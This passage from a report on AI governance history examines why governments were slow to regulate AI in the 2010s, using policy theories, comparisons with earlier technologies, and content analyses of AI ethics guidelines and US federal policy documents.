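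| Collingridge's dilemma | Early on, officials know too little to write good rules, and later, change costs too much | Refusal to act once the harms are known and still cheap to fix |
| Weak capacity | Officials have too few colleagues who understand the technology | Action by bodies with little expertise, or inaction by well-advised ones |
| Private ownership | Companies hold the knowledge, data and computers | Strict rules on other technologies that companies own |
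| Innovation and rivalry with China | Officials fear that rules would slow domestic firms and help a rival | Rules in places that are also competing, above all in China |
| Vagueness of "AI" | Legislators cannot agree on what a law would cover | Laws on equally vague subjects |

### Disasters and distant harms

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without official approval. Congress changed the law after a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this as an example of strict outside checks that followed a disaster. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues define the term narrowly as a sudden and fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that it could, and that the public and policymakers learn of at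 almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 fits this definition. It ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

*Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (2025) finds that AI has caused alarming incidents but no disasters. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The crash was sudden, harmful and public, but research that DeLeo and colleagues review suggests that a single event seldom leads to new policy, and that policymakers more often act after several similar events. Biased risk scores harmed people one at a time over years, and the pattern became visible only when reporters compiled the statistics.

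Smaller incidents did lead to narrower rules. Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits such incidents with Illinois's law on AI in job interviews, California's law requiring bots to identify themselves, and the pushback against an algorithm the British government used for sorting visa applications. An industry can also want rules before any disaster. Leaders of American aviation pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards, and Google lobbied for Nevada's law on driverless cars. Most AI companies in the 2010s could sell their products without permission, so they had less to gain from a law.

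Advanced AI seemed far off, which explains fairly well why policymakers neglected it, since the White House gave this as a reason in 2016 for leaving policy almost unchanged. But this cannot explain the treatment of COMPAS, a risk score that judges were already using.

### Speed and knowledge

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues helped popularise the term "pacing problem" with a 2011 book of essays. The term refers to innovation speeding up while legislatures and courts work at their old pace. For example, OpenAI published GPT-3 fifteen months after it announced GPT-2, while the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

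Yet some of the AI that worried people hardly changed. Northpointe developed COMPAS in the late 1990s, and it was still a questionnaire and a formula when ProPublica tested it. Legislators had well over a decade to write rules for such risk scores, and most did not. The pacing problem better explains why a law on language models might be out of date by the time it took effect than why there was no law on risk scores.

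The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's design is easy to change while it is new, but its effects become clear only as people build products with it, sell them widely and come to depend on them. By then, change is slow and expensive. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A different design might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet, but few people foresaw the problem when the system was new, and replacing it now would be a huge undertaking.

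Collingridge's dilemma fits the decade's uncertainty about general AI. It fits face recognition less well, because Buolamwini and Gebru had measured the errors by early 2018, and IBM and Microsoft showed within months that they could reduce them. Officials therefore had this knowledge while the technology was still easy to change.

### Expertise and ownership

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. The office wrote about 750 reports, including one in 1985 on AI research. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and the next year they closed the office, which cost a little over $20 million a year. When deep learning arrived, members of Congress had to rely on witnesses, their own small staffs and more general research services. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019)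 cites Ryan Calo's 2017 complaint that governments lacked expertise and suitable policy tools, and misunderstood what AI was.

The closure is weak evidence that a lack of expertise delayed AI policy, though supporters of a stronger Congress often cite it. The office only gave advice, which Congress could ignore. The British Parliament has had a similar office since 1989, and the House of Lords committee took plenty of expert evidence but still decided against a general law. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote its rules for driverless cars within a year, despite having little AI expertise. A shortage of experts may have mattered more after a policy was in place, for example when American agencies failed to produce the AI plans the White House had demanded.

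Companies also knew more about their systems because they owned them. Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022), in *Governing AI*, summarise Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman's argument that a few large technology platforms were making the rules for AI in practice. The platforms' market position turned their practices into standards, and they did not have to bargain with anybody.

However, governments have regulated other technologies that companies own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) points out that when genetically modified crops reached the market in the 1990s, officials regulated them without trying to build competing research programmes. They decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to show that a product was safe. Inspectors can stop a crop in a field or at a port more easily than they can stop software, but that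 enforcement problem does not depend on who owns the technology.

### Innovation, China and the word "AI"

Officials who understand a technology may still delay regulating it because they want it to grow. The wording of their refusals suggests that this happened with AI. The White House in 2016 and the House of Lords committee in 2018 both rejected general rules only for the time being. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against smothering the technology in bureaucracy "at this early stage". If ignorance had been the main reason for waiting, that reason should have weakened over those nine years as evidence accumulated, whereas a preference for growth need not have.

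Fear of losing to China strengthened this preference in Washington, where Senator Cruz had raised that fear at the first hearing on AI. But rivalry does not always prevent regulation. China planned its own AI laws in 2017 and soon required online services to label faked video. The European Union, which wanted to catch up with both countries, proposed the most extensive law of all. Competition with China therefore explains American reluctance better than it explains delay in general.

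The vagueness of the term "artificial intelligence" also caused trouble. According to Büthe and colleagues, the researchers who coined it in a 1955 grant application did not really define it. That may have helped science, because new methods could keep using the old name. In a statute, though, the definition determines who has duties and rights, and as late as 2022 committees of the European Parliament held widely different views on what AI was. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that "energy" and "environment" are also hard to define, yet many countries have ministries for both. They suggest picking out a manageable set of issues, such as AI in weapons or the large computers that AI needs. Illinois, for example, passed a law about AI in job interviews without a settled theory of intelligence.

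### The multiple streams framework

None of these explanations explains why a government acts in one year and not another. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain this in 1984 with the multiple streams framework, based on his study of the US federal government. He built on the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and meet partly by chance. Signé quotes the 1972 model's description of organisations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

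Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain the framework's parts:

1. **Problems.** Policymakers could attend to a great many problems and take only a few seriously. A disaster, a worrying statistic or a persuasive story can bring one to their attention, usually not for long.
2. **Policies.** Specialists develop proposals, often years before anybody asks for them. A proposal has a chance if it would work, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, is acceptable to the public and might appeal to elected politicians.
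3. **Politics.** Policymakers need a motive and an opportunity to act. A change in the national mood, pressure from interest groups or a new government can supply them.
4. **Windows.** When the three streams come together, a policy window opens for a short time. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who have been waiting with a favourite solution, try to attach it to the problem of the moment. Most windows close before anyone can use them.

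In Kingdon's model of policymaking, recognizing a problem need not come before developing a solution. His followers argue that policymakers may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists. Politicians' interest in AI may have faded in the 2010s partly because researchers had few concrete proposals, whereas a common account holds that experts had answers and politicians would not listen.

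### A worked example: AI in 2018

The problem stream had plenty of candidates in 2018. Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades* in February. In March a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Perry and Uuk list three conditions for a policy problem: people find the situation intolerable, the government can do something about it, and people accept that it is the government's business. Each of these cases could meet the conditions as a matter of discrimination, traffic safety or privacy, without officials having to think of them all as parts of one AI problem.

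Kingdon's five tests for the policy stream can be applied to two proposals of the time. The answers are rough judgements based on the official record.

| Test | General AI law | National strategy with research money |
|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Unclear, with no agreed definition of AI or of fairness | Yes, ministries already knew how to fund research |
| Does it fit specialists' values? | They disagreed | Mostly yes, and some of them would receive the money |
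| Is the cost tolerable? | Unknown, and largely for companies to bear | Yes, and known in advance |
| Would the public accept it? | Perhaps, but few people were asking for it | Probably, since it asked little of them |
| Might politicians favour it? | Hardly in Washington, more so in Brussels | Yes, almost everywhere |

The politics stream differed between capitals. In Washington, President Trump had ordered agencies in 2017 to find two regulations to repeal for each new one. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. It found, preliminarily, that academics led the debate on AI and politicians were relatively silent. In Brussels, the GDPR had just taken effect, so officials had recent experience of regulating technology companies.

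The framework therefore suggests that governments in 2018 would adopt strategies and spend money, which is what Britain, France and Germany did. It also suggests that a general law would have to wait for a political change. In the European Union, that came in 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. (The actual proposal took until April 2021.)

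Such a fit is easy to find when the outcome is already known, because some stream will always look weak in hindsight if a proposal failed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics have faulted many studies for applying the framework loosely, and that researchers use the same terms to mean different things. Schiff's count of the problems and events in American policy documents is a stricter test than a single worked example.

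### Four earlier technologies

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, so they are not a representative sample of new technologies.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and banned the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. This secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. Later efforts to control nuclear weapons focused on things that inspectors could count or detect, such as uranium, missiles and test explosions. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired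 them.

Biologists restricted genetic engineering research before anybody was hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, where the Future of Life Institute would hold its AI conference in 2017, and agreed on conditions for starting again. Vermeer attributes their success to the small size of the community and a discussion limited to technical safety. Soviet scientists joined the consensus while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme, so the agreement was a poor guide to what states would do.

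The internet seemed to threaten nobody at first, and the US government left the network's technical standards largely to engineers. One of the engineers' organisations later refused an American request to change the internet's protocols so that officials could intercept communications more easily.

The history of encryption shows that early rules can be bad ones. The US government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until the late 1990s. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Manufacturers also built deliberately weak versions for export, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice in 2023.

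On this evidence, governments acted fastest when the danger was concrete and they could control a physical object. In the 2010s, AI posed little concrete danger and gave governments little physical to control. Its products were software, which is easy to copy, and the United States did not restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022.

### How the starting date changes the answer

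The next table shows the number of years from each technology's first demonstration to its first official guidelines and to its first binding rule. For AI, it uses the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act because both cover the technology in general.

| Technology and starting point | First official guidelines | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, from the first test in 1945 | None before the statute | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 (1 year) |
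| Internet, from the first ARPANET message in 1969 | Internet Activities Board's memo on ethics, 1989 (20 years) | US Communications Decency Act, 1996 (27 years) |
| Public-key encryption, from its publication in 1976 | Voluntary review of research papers, 1981 (5 years) | Existing controls on arms exports (0 years) |
| Recombinant DNA, from the key experiments of 1973 | US National Institutes of Health, 1976 (3 years) | British regulations, 1978 (5 years) |
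| AI, from the first theorem-proving program in 1956 | OECD, 2019 (63 years) | EU AI Act, 2024 (68 years) |
| AI, from the image-recognition contest of 2012 | OECD, 2019 (7 years) | EU AI Act, 2024 (12 years) |
| AI, from GPT-3 in 2020 | Already in place | EU AI Act, 2024 (4 years) |

Several dates are debatable. Vermeer dates the American guidelines on DNA to 1975, the year of the conference, but the National Institutes of Health issued them in June 1976. The start of internet regulation is also debatable, because older laws on fraud and telephones already covered some of what people did online.

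Measuring from 1956 makes AI policy look extremely late, because there was little to regulate for most of that time. The year 2012 is a fairer starting point for the machine-learning systems that officials were discussing in the 2010s. Measured from 2012, general policy on AI came more slowly than policy on nuclear weapons or genetic engineering and much faster than policy on the internet. The principles came before GPT-3, so policy looks early when measured from that model.

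The choice of which rule to count matters as much. A driverless car from Stanford completed a 132-mile desert course in 2005, and Nevada passed its law on driverless cars six years later. For that use of AI, the law followed about as quickly as the British regulations on DNA did.

### Lessons from international agreements

Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres that studied advanced AI, asked in 2020 whether the world needed a single international organisation for AI. To answer this, they examined the history of trade, climate and environmental agreements.

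International agreements are usually slow. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed in eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a cut of 38 per cent, partly because it had 125 parties and partly because it also covered services and intellectual property. Cihon and colleagues cite research suggesting that negotiations over a new technology are especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies and some governments know far more than others. They thought AI met both conditions.

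They also describe a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it binds them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement settled for pledges with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The AI principles that the G20 supported in 2019 are a similar bargain, since they have the support of both China and the United States but place no legal duty on either.

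A central body can also be slow to correct its mistakes. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed AI organisation could be worse than a patchwork of smaller ones, and advised governments to watch for a while whether the existing bodies were working together or hindering each other.

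Their history makes the lack of an AI treaty in 2020 look ordinary. It is much less useful for judging national parliaments, which can pass a law without the agreement of 124 other countries.

### Was the law really behind?

Some scholars reject the premise that policy followed AI late. In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis in 2023, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argued against the familiar view that law lags behind technology, which Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society, calls the "law-lag" narrative. In Doezema and Frahm's view, governments had been helping to build AI all along through research grants, tax breaks and national strategies, and had chosen soft principles so as not to hold it back. They point out that even the draft AI Act's stated aim was to encourage people to embrace AI and companies to develop it. The draft left out general-purpose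 systems such as the one behind ChatGPT, which they attribute partly to lobbying by large technology companies rather than to lawmakers being caught by surprise.

The number of policies supports them. Büthe and colleagues report that by 2021 the OECD had identified 1,459 AI measures among its members, from funding to binding regulations.

Kim takes nearly the opposite view. The US Defense Department started ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and for two decades federal agencies set the research agenda and the technical rules, so private firms worked within a framework that the state had designed. But companies built large language models with their own money and for their own purposes, and industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. Kim argues that governments therefore lost influence over the technology and could no longer see clearly where it was going.

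The two accounts mostly describe different periods. Kim's figure is from 2024, whereas universities released most of the leading machine-learning models until about 2014, and public grants had sustained neural network research in Canada when it was out of fashion. Governments were involved while scientists developed the methods, but had little involvement as companies turned them into very large systems.

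States had policies on AI well before ChatGPT, as Doezema and Frahm point out, but funding a technology is different from setting conditions on its use. Canada first funded AI researchers through its 2017 strategy, then set conditions on the use of AI in its 2019 directive, which applied only to the government itself.

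## Content analysis: what ethics guidelines and US policy papers said

Few documents of the 2010s placed legal conditions on companies' use of AI, but a great many contained principles for it. Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard's internet research centre, recalled in a Berkman Klein Center (2020) interview that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about a new set of principles "every other day". She collected them in browser tabs and printouts. The same words kept coming up, but she could not tell how similar the documents were.

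Researchers can answer such a question with content analysis, which has four steps:

1. They set rules for which documents to include.
2. They write a codebook, a list of topics with a definition of each.
3. They read the documents and attach a code wherever a topic appears.
4. They count the codes. In careful studies, a second person codes the same documents separately and the two compare results.

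The numbers depend on judgement at every step. If a company writes that everybody should be able to afford AI, researchers have to decide whether to count that as fairness, social benefit or a separate category. Documents look more alike when the categories are broad.

### Counting the principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich made one of the best-known counts of AI ethics guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They looked for documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek in which an institution took a moral position on AI. No database of such documents existed, so they began with four web pages that listed them, which yielded 27. Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI" added 28, and the references in those documents led to another 17. The team found 12 more before it stopped looking on 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. They included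 the Asilomar principles, the 2016 White House report and the 2018 House of Lords report.

One researcher attached 3,457 codes to these texts, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers then sorted the principles into 11 groups. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Solidarity appeared in only six and sustainability in only 14, although training AI uses a lot of energy.

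The agreement partly reflects how the principles were grouped. Jobin and colleagues put discrimination, diversity, access to AI and the right to appeal against a decision into the single group "justice and fairness", so the 68 documents in it did not all ask for the same thing. Some organisations also appear on the list more than once, with two editions of the IEEE engineers' guidance and three annual reports from the AI Now Institute.

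The United States and Britain together produced more than a third of the documents. None came from China or from any country in Africa or South America. The choice of languages may explain some of these gaps, so the study is better evidence of what rich Western countries and Japan were publishing than of views worldwide.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld and four colleagues, used a smaller and more deliberate sample of 36 prominent documents. These came from different kinds of organisation and different regions, including China and Latin America but no African country. The team coded them by hand into eight themes. Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 35 each, and human control of technology in about 70 per cent. The newer documents tended to cover all eight themes, which Fjeld's team took as a sign that the authors were converging. The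 authors may also have been copying one another, and prominent documents are the most likely to be copied.

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) focused more on differences. The researchers kept 112 of 224 candidate documents. Organisations based in 25 countries had published these between January 2016 and July 2019. All were available in English, and most came from high-income countries and other world powers. Two people separately scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was missing, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. The coders spent more than 40 hours in meetings to settle their disagreements.

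Social responsibility, transparency, fairness, privacy and safety ranked highest, much as in the earlier studies. The agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because the team had used the Zurich list to check its own collection for gaps. The comparison between sectors was new.

| | Public bodies | Non-governmental organisations | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
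| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Average number of topics, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Discussed how a particular law applied to AI | More than half | About a third | About a fifth |

Companies focused on their customers and on problems that engineers might fix, such as biased software. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth. About three quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, while about three quarters of the public bodies' documents drew on wider consultation. But when companies did take up a topic, they discussed it in about as much depth as the others.

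Advanced AI was among the least common topics in the documents. Most of those that discussed it, or threats to humanity's survival, treated the danger as uncertain or unrealistic. So the researchers at Oxford and Cambridge who worried about advanced AI had little influence on the decade's principles, even though they had written some of the documents.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, reported the even starker result that none of the 21 guidelines he compared discussed a hostile general AI or a threat to humanity's existence. That cannot be right, because his sample included the White House report, which has a passage on superintelligence, and the Asilomar principles, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Hagendorff worked alone, and a second coder would probably have caught the mistake.

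### The same words with different meanings

Writers who called for transparent AI disagreed about what its makers should reveal. In the Zurich sample, the answers included the source code, the data, the system's limitations, the money invested in it and the fact that an organisation was using AI. Data protection authorities and non-profit groups tended to favour audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some principles conflicted. For example, collecting more data about more kinds of people can reduce bias, but it is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data. Few of the guidelines explained which principle should take priority.

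Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, set out the most developed version of this criticism by comparing AI with medicine. Several reviewers had noticed that AI's principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are to respect patients' autonomy, to do good, to avoid harm and to be just. Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the resemblance was misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacked:

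- **A common aim.** Doctors owe a duty to the patient, while developers at a company answer to its shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have long-standing norms, which they have revised after abuses such as the experiments in Nazi Germany.
- **Methods for applying principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees and written policies for difficult cases.
- **Penalties.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue.

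Programmers don't need a licence in most countries. The two main professional associations, the IEEE and the ACM, can expel members, but expelled members can still write software. Mittelstadt also cited a study which found that the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He cited a review of many studies across different occupations, which found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour. Codes worked only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

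Those findings are stronger evidence than the analogy with medicine, which took a long time to develop its safeguards. The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847, a century before the Nuremberg Code on human experiments. Most of the AI principles were less than three years old when Mittelstadt wrote, and he accepted that stronger professional standards could follow. He suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition.

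Companies that took a principle seriously also faced an incentive problem. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) treats compliance with ethics guidelines as a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates but each has a reason not to. A company that delays a product to test it for bias bears the whole cost, while a rival that skips the test gets to market sooner. If nobody enforces the guideline, the careful company may stop testing too.

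Some researchers accepted these criticisms but still found a use for principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) concedes that principles were vague and provided little accountability, but proposes using them as a standard for companies' internal audits. If a company has promised to avoid unfair bias, its auditors can list the ways a new product might break that promise and check for them before release. This gives a vague promise some practical meaning, though the company still chooses the promise, employs the auditors and decides what to do about their report.

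### Ethics washing

Critics went further and accused companies of ethics washing, or publishing principles to avoid binding rules. According to Hagendorff, a company could write guidelines, use ethics in its public relations and join an association such as the Partnership on AI, then suggest to legislators that the industry was governing itself and needed no special laws. It could also calm its critics without changing what they objected to. Companies that asked for legislation, as Google had recently done, kept their requests vague. Mittelstadt agreed that ethics declarations gave policymakers a reason not to regulate. The accusation became more credible in spring 2019, when Google announced an outside ethics council and dissolved it within days.

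The sector comparison partly supports the charge. Companies wrote least about law, and they gave high priority to social responsibility and trust, which are easy to endorse. When Schiff and colleagues designed their codebook, they considered recording whether each document had a plan for monitoring compliance, but they dropped the idea, partly because so few documents had one.

But governments and charities mostly left out monitoring too, and charities are not suspected of publishing principles to escape regulation. Companies' documents were also much shorter, and many were meant for customers, who have little use for a discussion of statutes. Schiff, Biddle and Borenstein proposed a typology of organisations' reasons for publishing AI ethics documents. They thought an organisation could have several motives at once, so a company might sincerely want to behave well and also want credit for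 it.

To prove ethics washing, researchers would have to find a bill that legislators dropped or weakened because companies had published principles. It is plausible that some companies hoped for this result, but content analysis of guidelines cannot show whether or how often they achieved it.

### From soft law to statute

Defenders of soft law reply that it helped prepare for legislation by giving governments common terms. Readers can check this claim, at least for the definition of AI, by comparing the wording of successive documents.

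| Text | Date | What an AI system is | Its objectives | Its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | May 2019 | "Machine-based system" | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act | January 2021 | "Machine-based system" | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| European Commission's draft AI Act | April 2021 | "Software" made with listed techniques | "Human-defined" | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
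| OECD Recommendation, revised | November 2023 | "Machine-based system" | "Explicit or implicit" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | "Machine-based system" | "Explicit or implicit" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

The American statute took the core of its definition of AI almost word for word from the OECD, which had adopted it twenty months earlier. Congress passed the law as part of the annual defence authorisation, over President Trump's veto. It organised federal research on AI and set up an office to coordinate it, but placed no general duties on companies and did not make the OECD's principles binding.

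The EU and the OECD influenced each other's definitions of AI. The Commission's draft listed "content" among the things an AI system can produce, and the OECD added the word two and a half years later. The EU's negotiators then adopted most of the OECD's revised wording, so the EU drew on a text rewritten after ChatGPT as well as on the soft law of the 2010s. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, writes that the popularity of generative AI largely blindsided European policymakers and altered the definition of AI.

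The influence of a principle on law is harder to trace. Under the OECD's 2019 principles, organisations should make people aware when they are dealing with an AI system. The EU's AI Act turns much the same idea into a legal duty, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. This does not show that the OECD principles put the idea into European law, because California had already passed a statute in 2018 against bots that hide what they are in order to sell things or influence votes.

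On this evidence, soft law saved legislators some drafting and made it easier for countries to use the same terms, but it did not settle who would have which obligations or what would happen if they failed to meet them.

### Sixty-three American documents

For his 2023 study of American policy, Schiff used a collection of key federal documents on AI from the website of the coordinating office that Congress created. The collection held 66 documents from January 2016 to December 2020, and he removed one duplicate and two that barely mentioned AI. The remaining 63 came to about 2,300 pages and included strategies, budgets, technical reports, requests for public comment and a few international agreements. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs, recording the problems, solutions and events in each, and whether the writers presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition.

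He wanted to know whether the government was treating AI like earlier technologies. He called an approach "traditional" if it aimed at economic growth and national strength and relied on experts, and "transformative" if it put social goals first and gave the public a real part in decisions. Problems such as privacy, safety and trust could fit either approach, so he classed them as "hybrid".

Long documents could have distorted the results, so Schiff gave each document equal weight when he ranked topics. Suppose one long report mentions bias 90 times and jobs 10 times, and a short one mentions jobs 10 times and never mentions bias. In a simple count, bias makes up 82 per cent of the mentions. With equal weights, its share is the average of 90 per cent and zero, which is 45 per cent.

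The next table shows how many of the documents contained each kind of material.

| Content | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| AI as a matter of innovation | 59 |
| AI as a matter of ethics | 57 |
| Security or military problems | 54 |
| Problems of workforce and education | 49 |
| Unfairness or bias | 41 |
| AI as a matter of international competition | 37 |
| Inequality or inclusion | 28 |
| Human or civil rights | 25 |
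| Public engagement as a solution | 24 |
| A protest, scandal or disaster | 10 |

The figure of 57 shows that federal officials had heard of AI ethics. Schiff thought the amount of attention might be unprecedented for a new technology. But a document with one sentence on ethics counted the same as one with fifty pages. He found that innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and international competition in four.

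Protests, scandals and disasters appeared even less often. Schiff found 274 mentions of what he called focusing events, and classed nearly 96 per cent as traditional. The traditional events included technical advances, computers' victories at games, military and political moves by other countries, and the adoption of AI by companies and agencies. The documents contained very few of the cases that had made news, such as biased face recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Warnings from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either. Schiff counted experts' concerns as traditional, so more warnings of this kind would have raised the 96 per cent figure.

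His definition of a focusing event was much looser than the usual one, which requires sudden harm or the threat of it. It included events that hurt nobody, such as a program beating a Go champion. On the usual definition, most of the 274 mentions would not count, and the government's own papers would contain hardly any focusing events. This supports the view that no disaster pushed AI up the American agenda. It also suggests that officials had other prompts, since a technical advance or a Chinese strategy could lead them to fund research.

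Similarly, about 84 per cent of the numbers that officials used to show the size of a problem concerned matters such as the economy, education, military strength or technical performance, rather than poverty, unfairness or harm.

### What happened to the ethical concerns

The most common problem in the documents was that the country might fail to gain the benefits of AI. This and three other traditional problems made up 44 per cent of all the problems mentioned. Fairness, inequality, rights, vulnerable groups and making AI follow human values together accounted for about 16 per cent. Artificial general intelligence, monopolies and misinformation came up so rarely that Schiff left them out of the ranking.

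The same preference appeared in the solutions. Just over half involved cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or worker training. Standards, risk assessments and reporting were less common. An agency could use these to protect the public or simply to make AI work better, and Schiff saw them as the most likely way for ethical concerns to become practical measures.

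Ethics often appeared in introductions and mission statements but got less attention in the detailed sections. Writers also tended to value it as a means to other ends. The Department of Commerce worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The Department of Homeland Security thought that public trust would protect its own reputation. Making AI fairer would serve both aims, but so would persuading people that it was already fair.

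The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were partial exceptions because they were unusually active in setting out ethical concerns. The Air Force wrote that AI "is not the solution to every problem". These agencies had a practical reason to take ethics seriously, because a weapon that its operators cannot trust may kill the wrong people.

The public had a small role. Officials promised to serve, educate and reassure people but rarely planned to ask for their views. Only 13 documents treated public opinion as something to consider. Proposals to involve experts, by contrast, often named the people, institutions and even dates.

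Schiff gave three main explanations for the gap between ethical language and specific measures. The first two come from John Kingdon's tests for whether a proposal can survive.

- **Technical feasibility.** Officials could more easily adopt an ethical aim if engineers seemed to have a fix for it. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported broad agreement that AI standards should take account of ethics, but added that it was "not clear how that should be done".
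- **Value acceptability.** Protecting privacy or correcting a biased program fitted American ideas about regulating technology. Redistributing wealth or strictly limiting AI as a precaution did not. Many documents called for retraining workers, but almost none proposed a stronger social safety net or redistributive taxes.
- **Agency habits.** Each agency turned general principles into the kind of work it already did. The road safety agency could deal with crashes and hacked cars, but widespread inequality was outside its job.

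The evidence for technical feasibility is the most direct, because a standards agency admitted the difficulty in writing. The conflict between definitions of a fair risk score shows that the difficulty was real. Schiff also compared government-wide documents with those of single agencies and found tentative support for the influence of agency habits. Value acceptability is harder to test because Donald Trump was president for most of the period, so the documents may reflect his administration's preferences rather than lasting American values.

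Schiff mentioned other possibilities, including a shortage of skilled people to promote ethical proposals. He thought campaigners who turned their concerns into workable measures might find officials willing to listen. That fits what participants remembered of the decade, when researchers had warnings but few draft rules.

### How far to trust the American figures

Schiff coded all the documents himself. He recoded a sample to improve his consistency and took advice from other experts, but there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him. This matters most for codes that need interpretation. For example, another researcher might have classed some passages on privacy or trust as ethical where Schiff saw a mixture of motives. Protests and fatal crashes are easier to recognise, so his finding that few documents mentioned such events is more reliable than his percentages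 for problems and solutions.

The sample came almost entirely from the executive branch and did not include congressional hearings, speeches, bills or private lobbying. Schiff acknowledged that scandals might have influenced legislators or the public even though agencies rarely wrote about them. A government office had also chosen the documents to display its priorities, and it had little reason to pick documents that focused on failures.

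A count also does not show which words had force, since one sentence in a binding order can change more than a chapter of a report. But the larger pattern does not depend on Schiff's judgement alone. The people who coded the 112 international documents also found many ethical aims and very few plans to monitor them. In the United States, at least, official documents were expressing ethical concerns by 2020, while progress was slow in writing specific measures and making agencies responsible for them.

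The American results do not hold for every government. Canada's 2019 directive turned general worries about automated decisions into instructions that civil servants could follow.

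## Surveys and attention data: what experts, the public and Congress thought of AI

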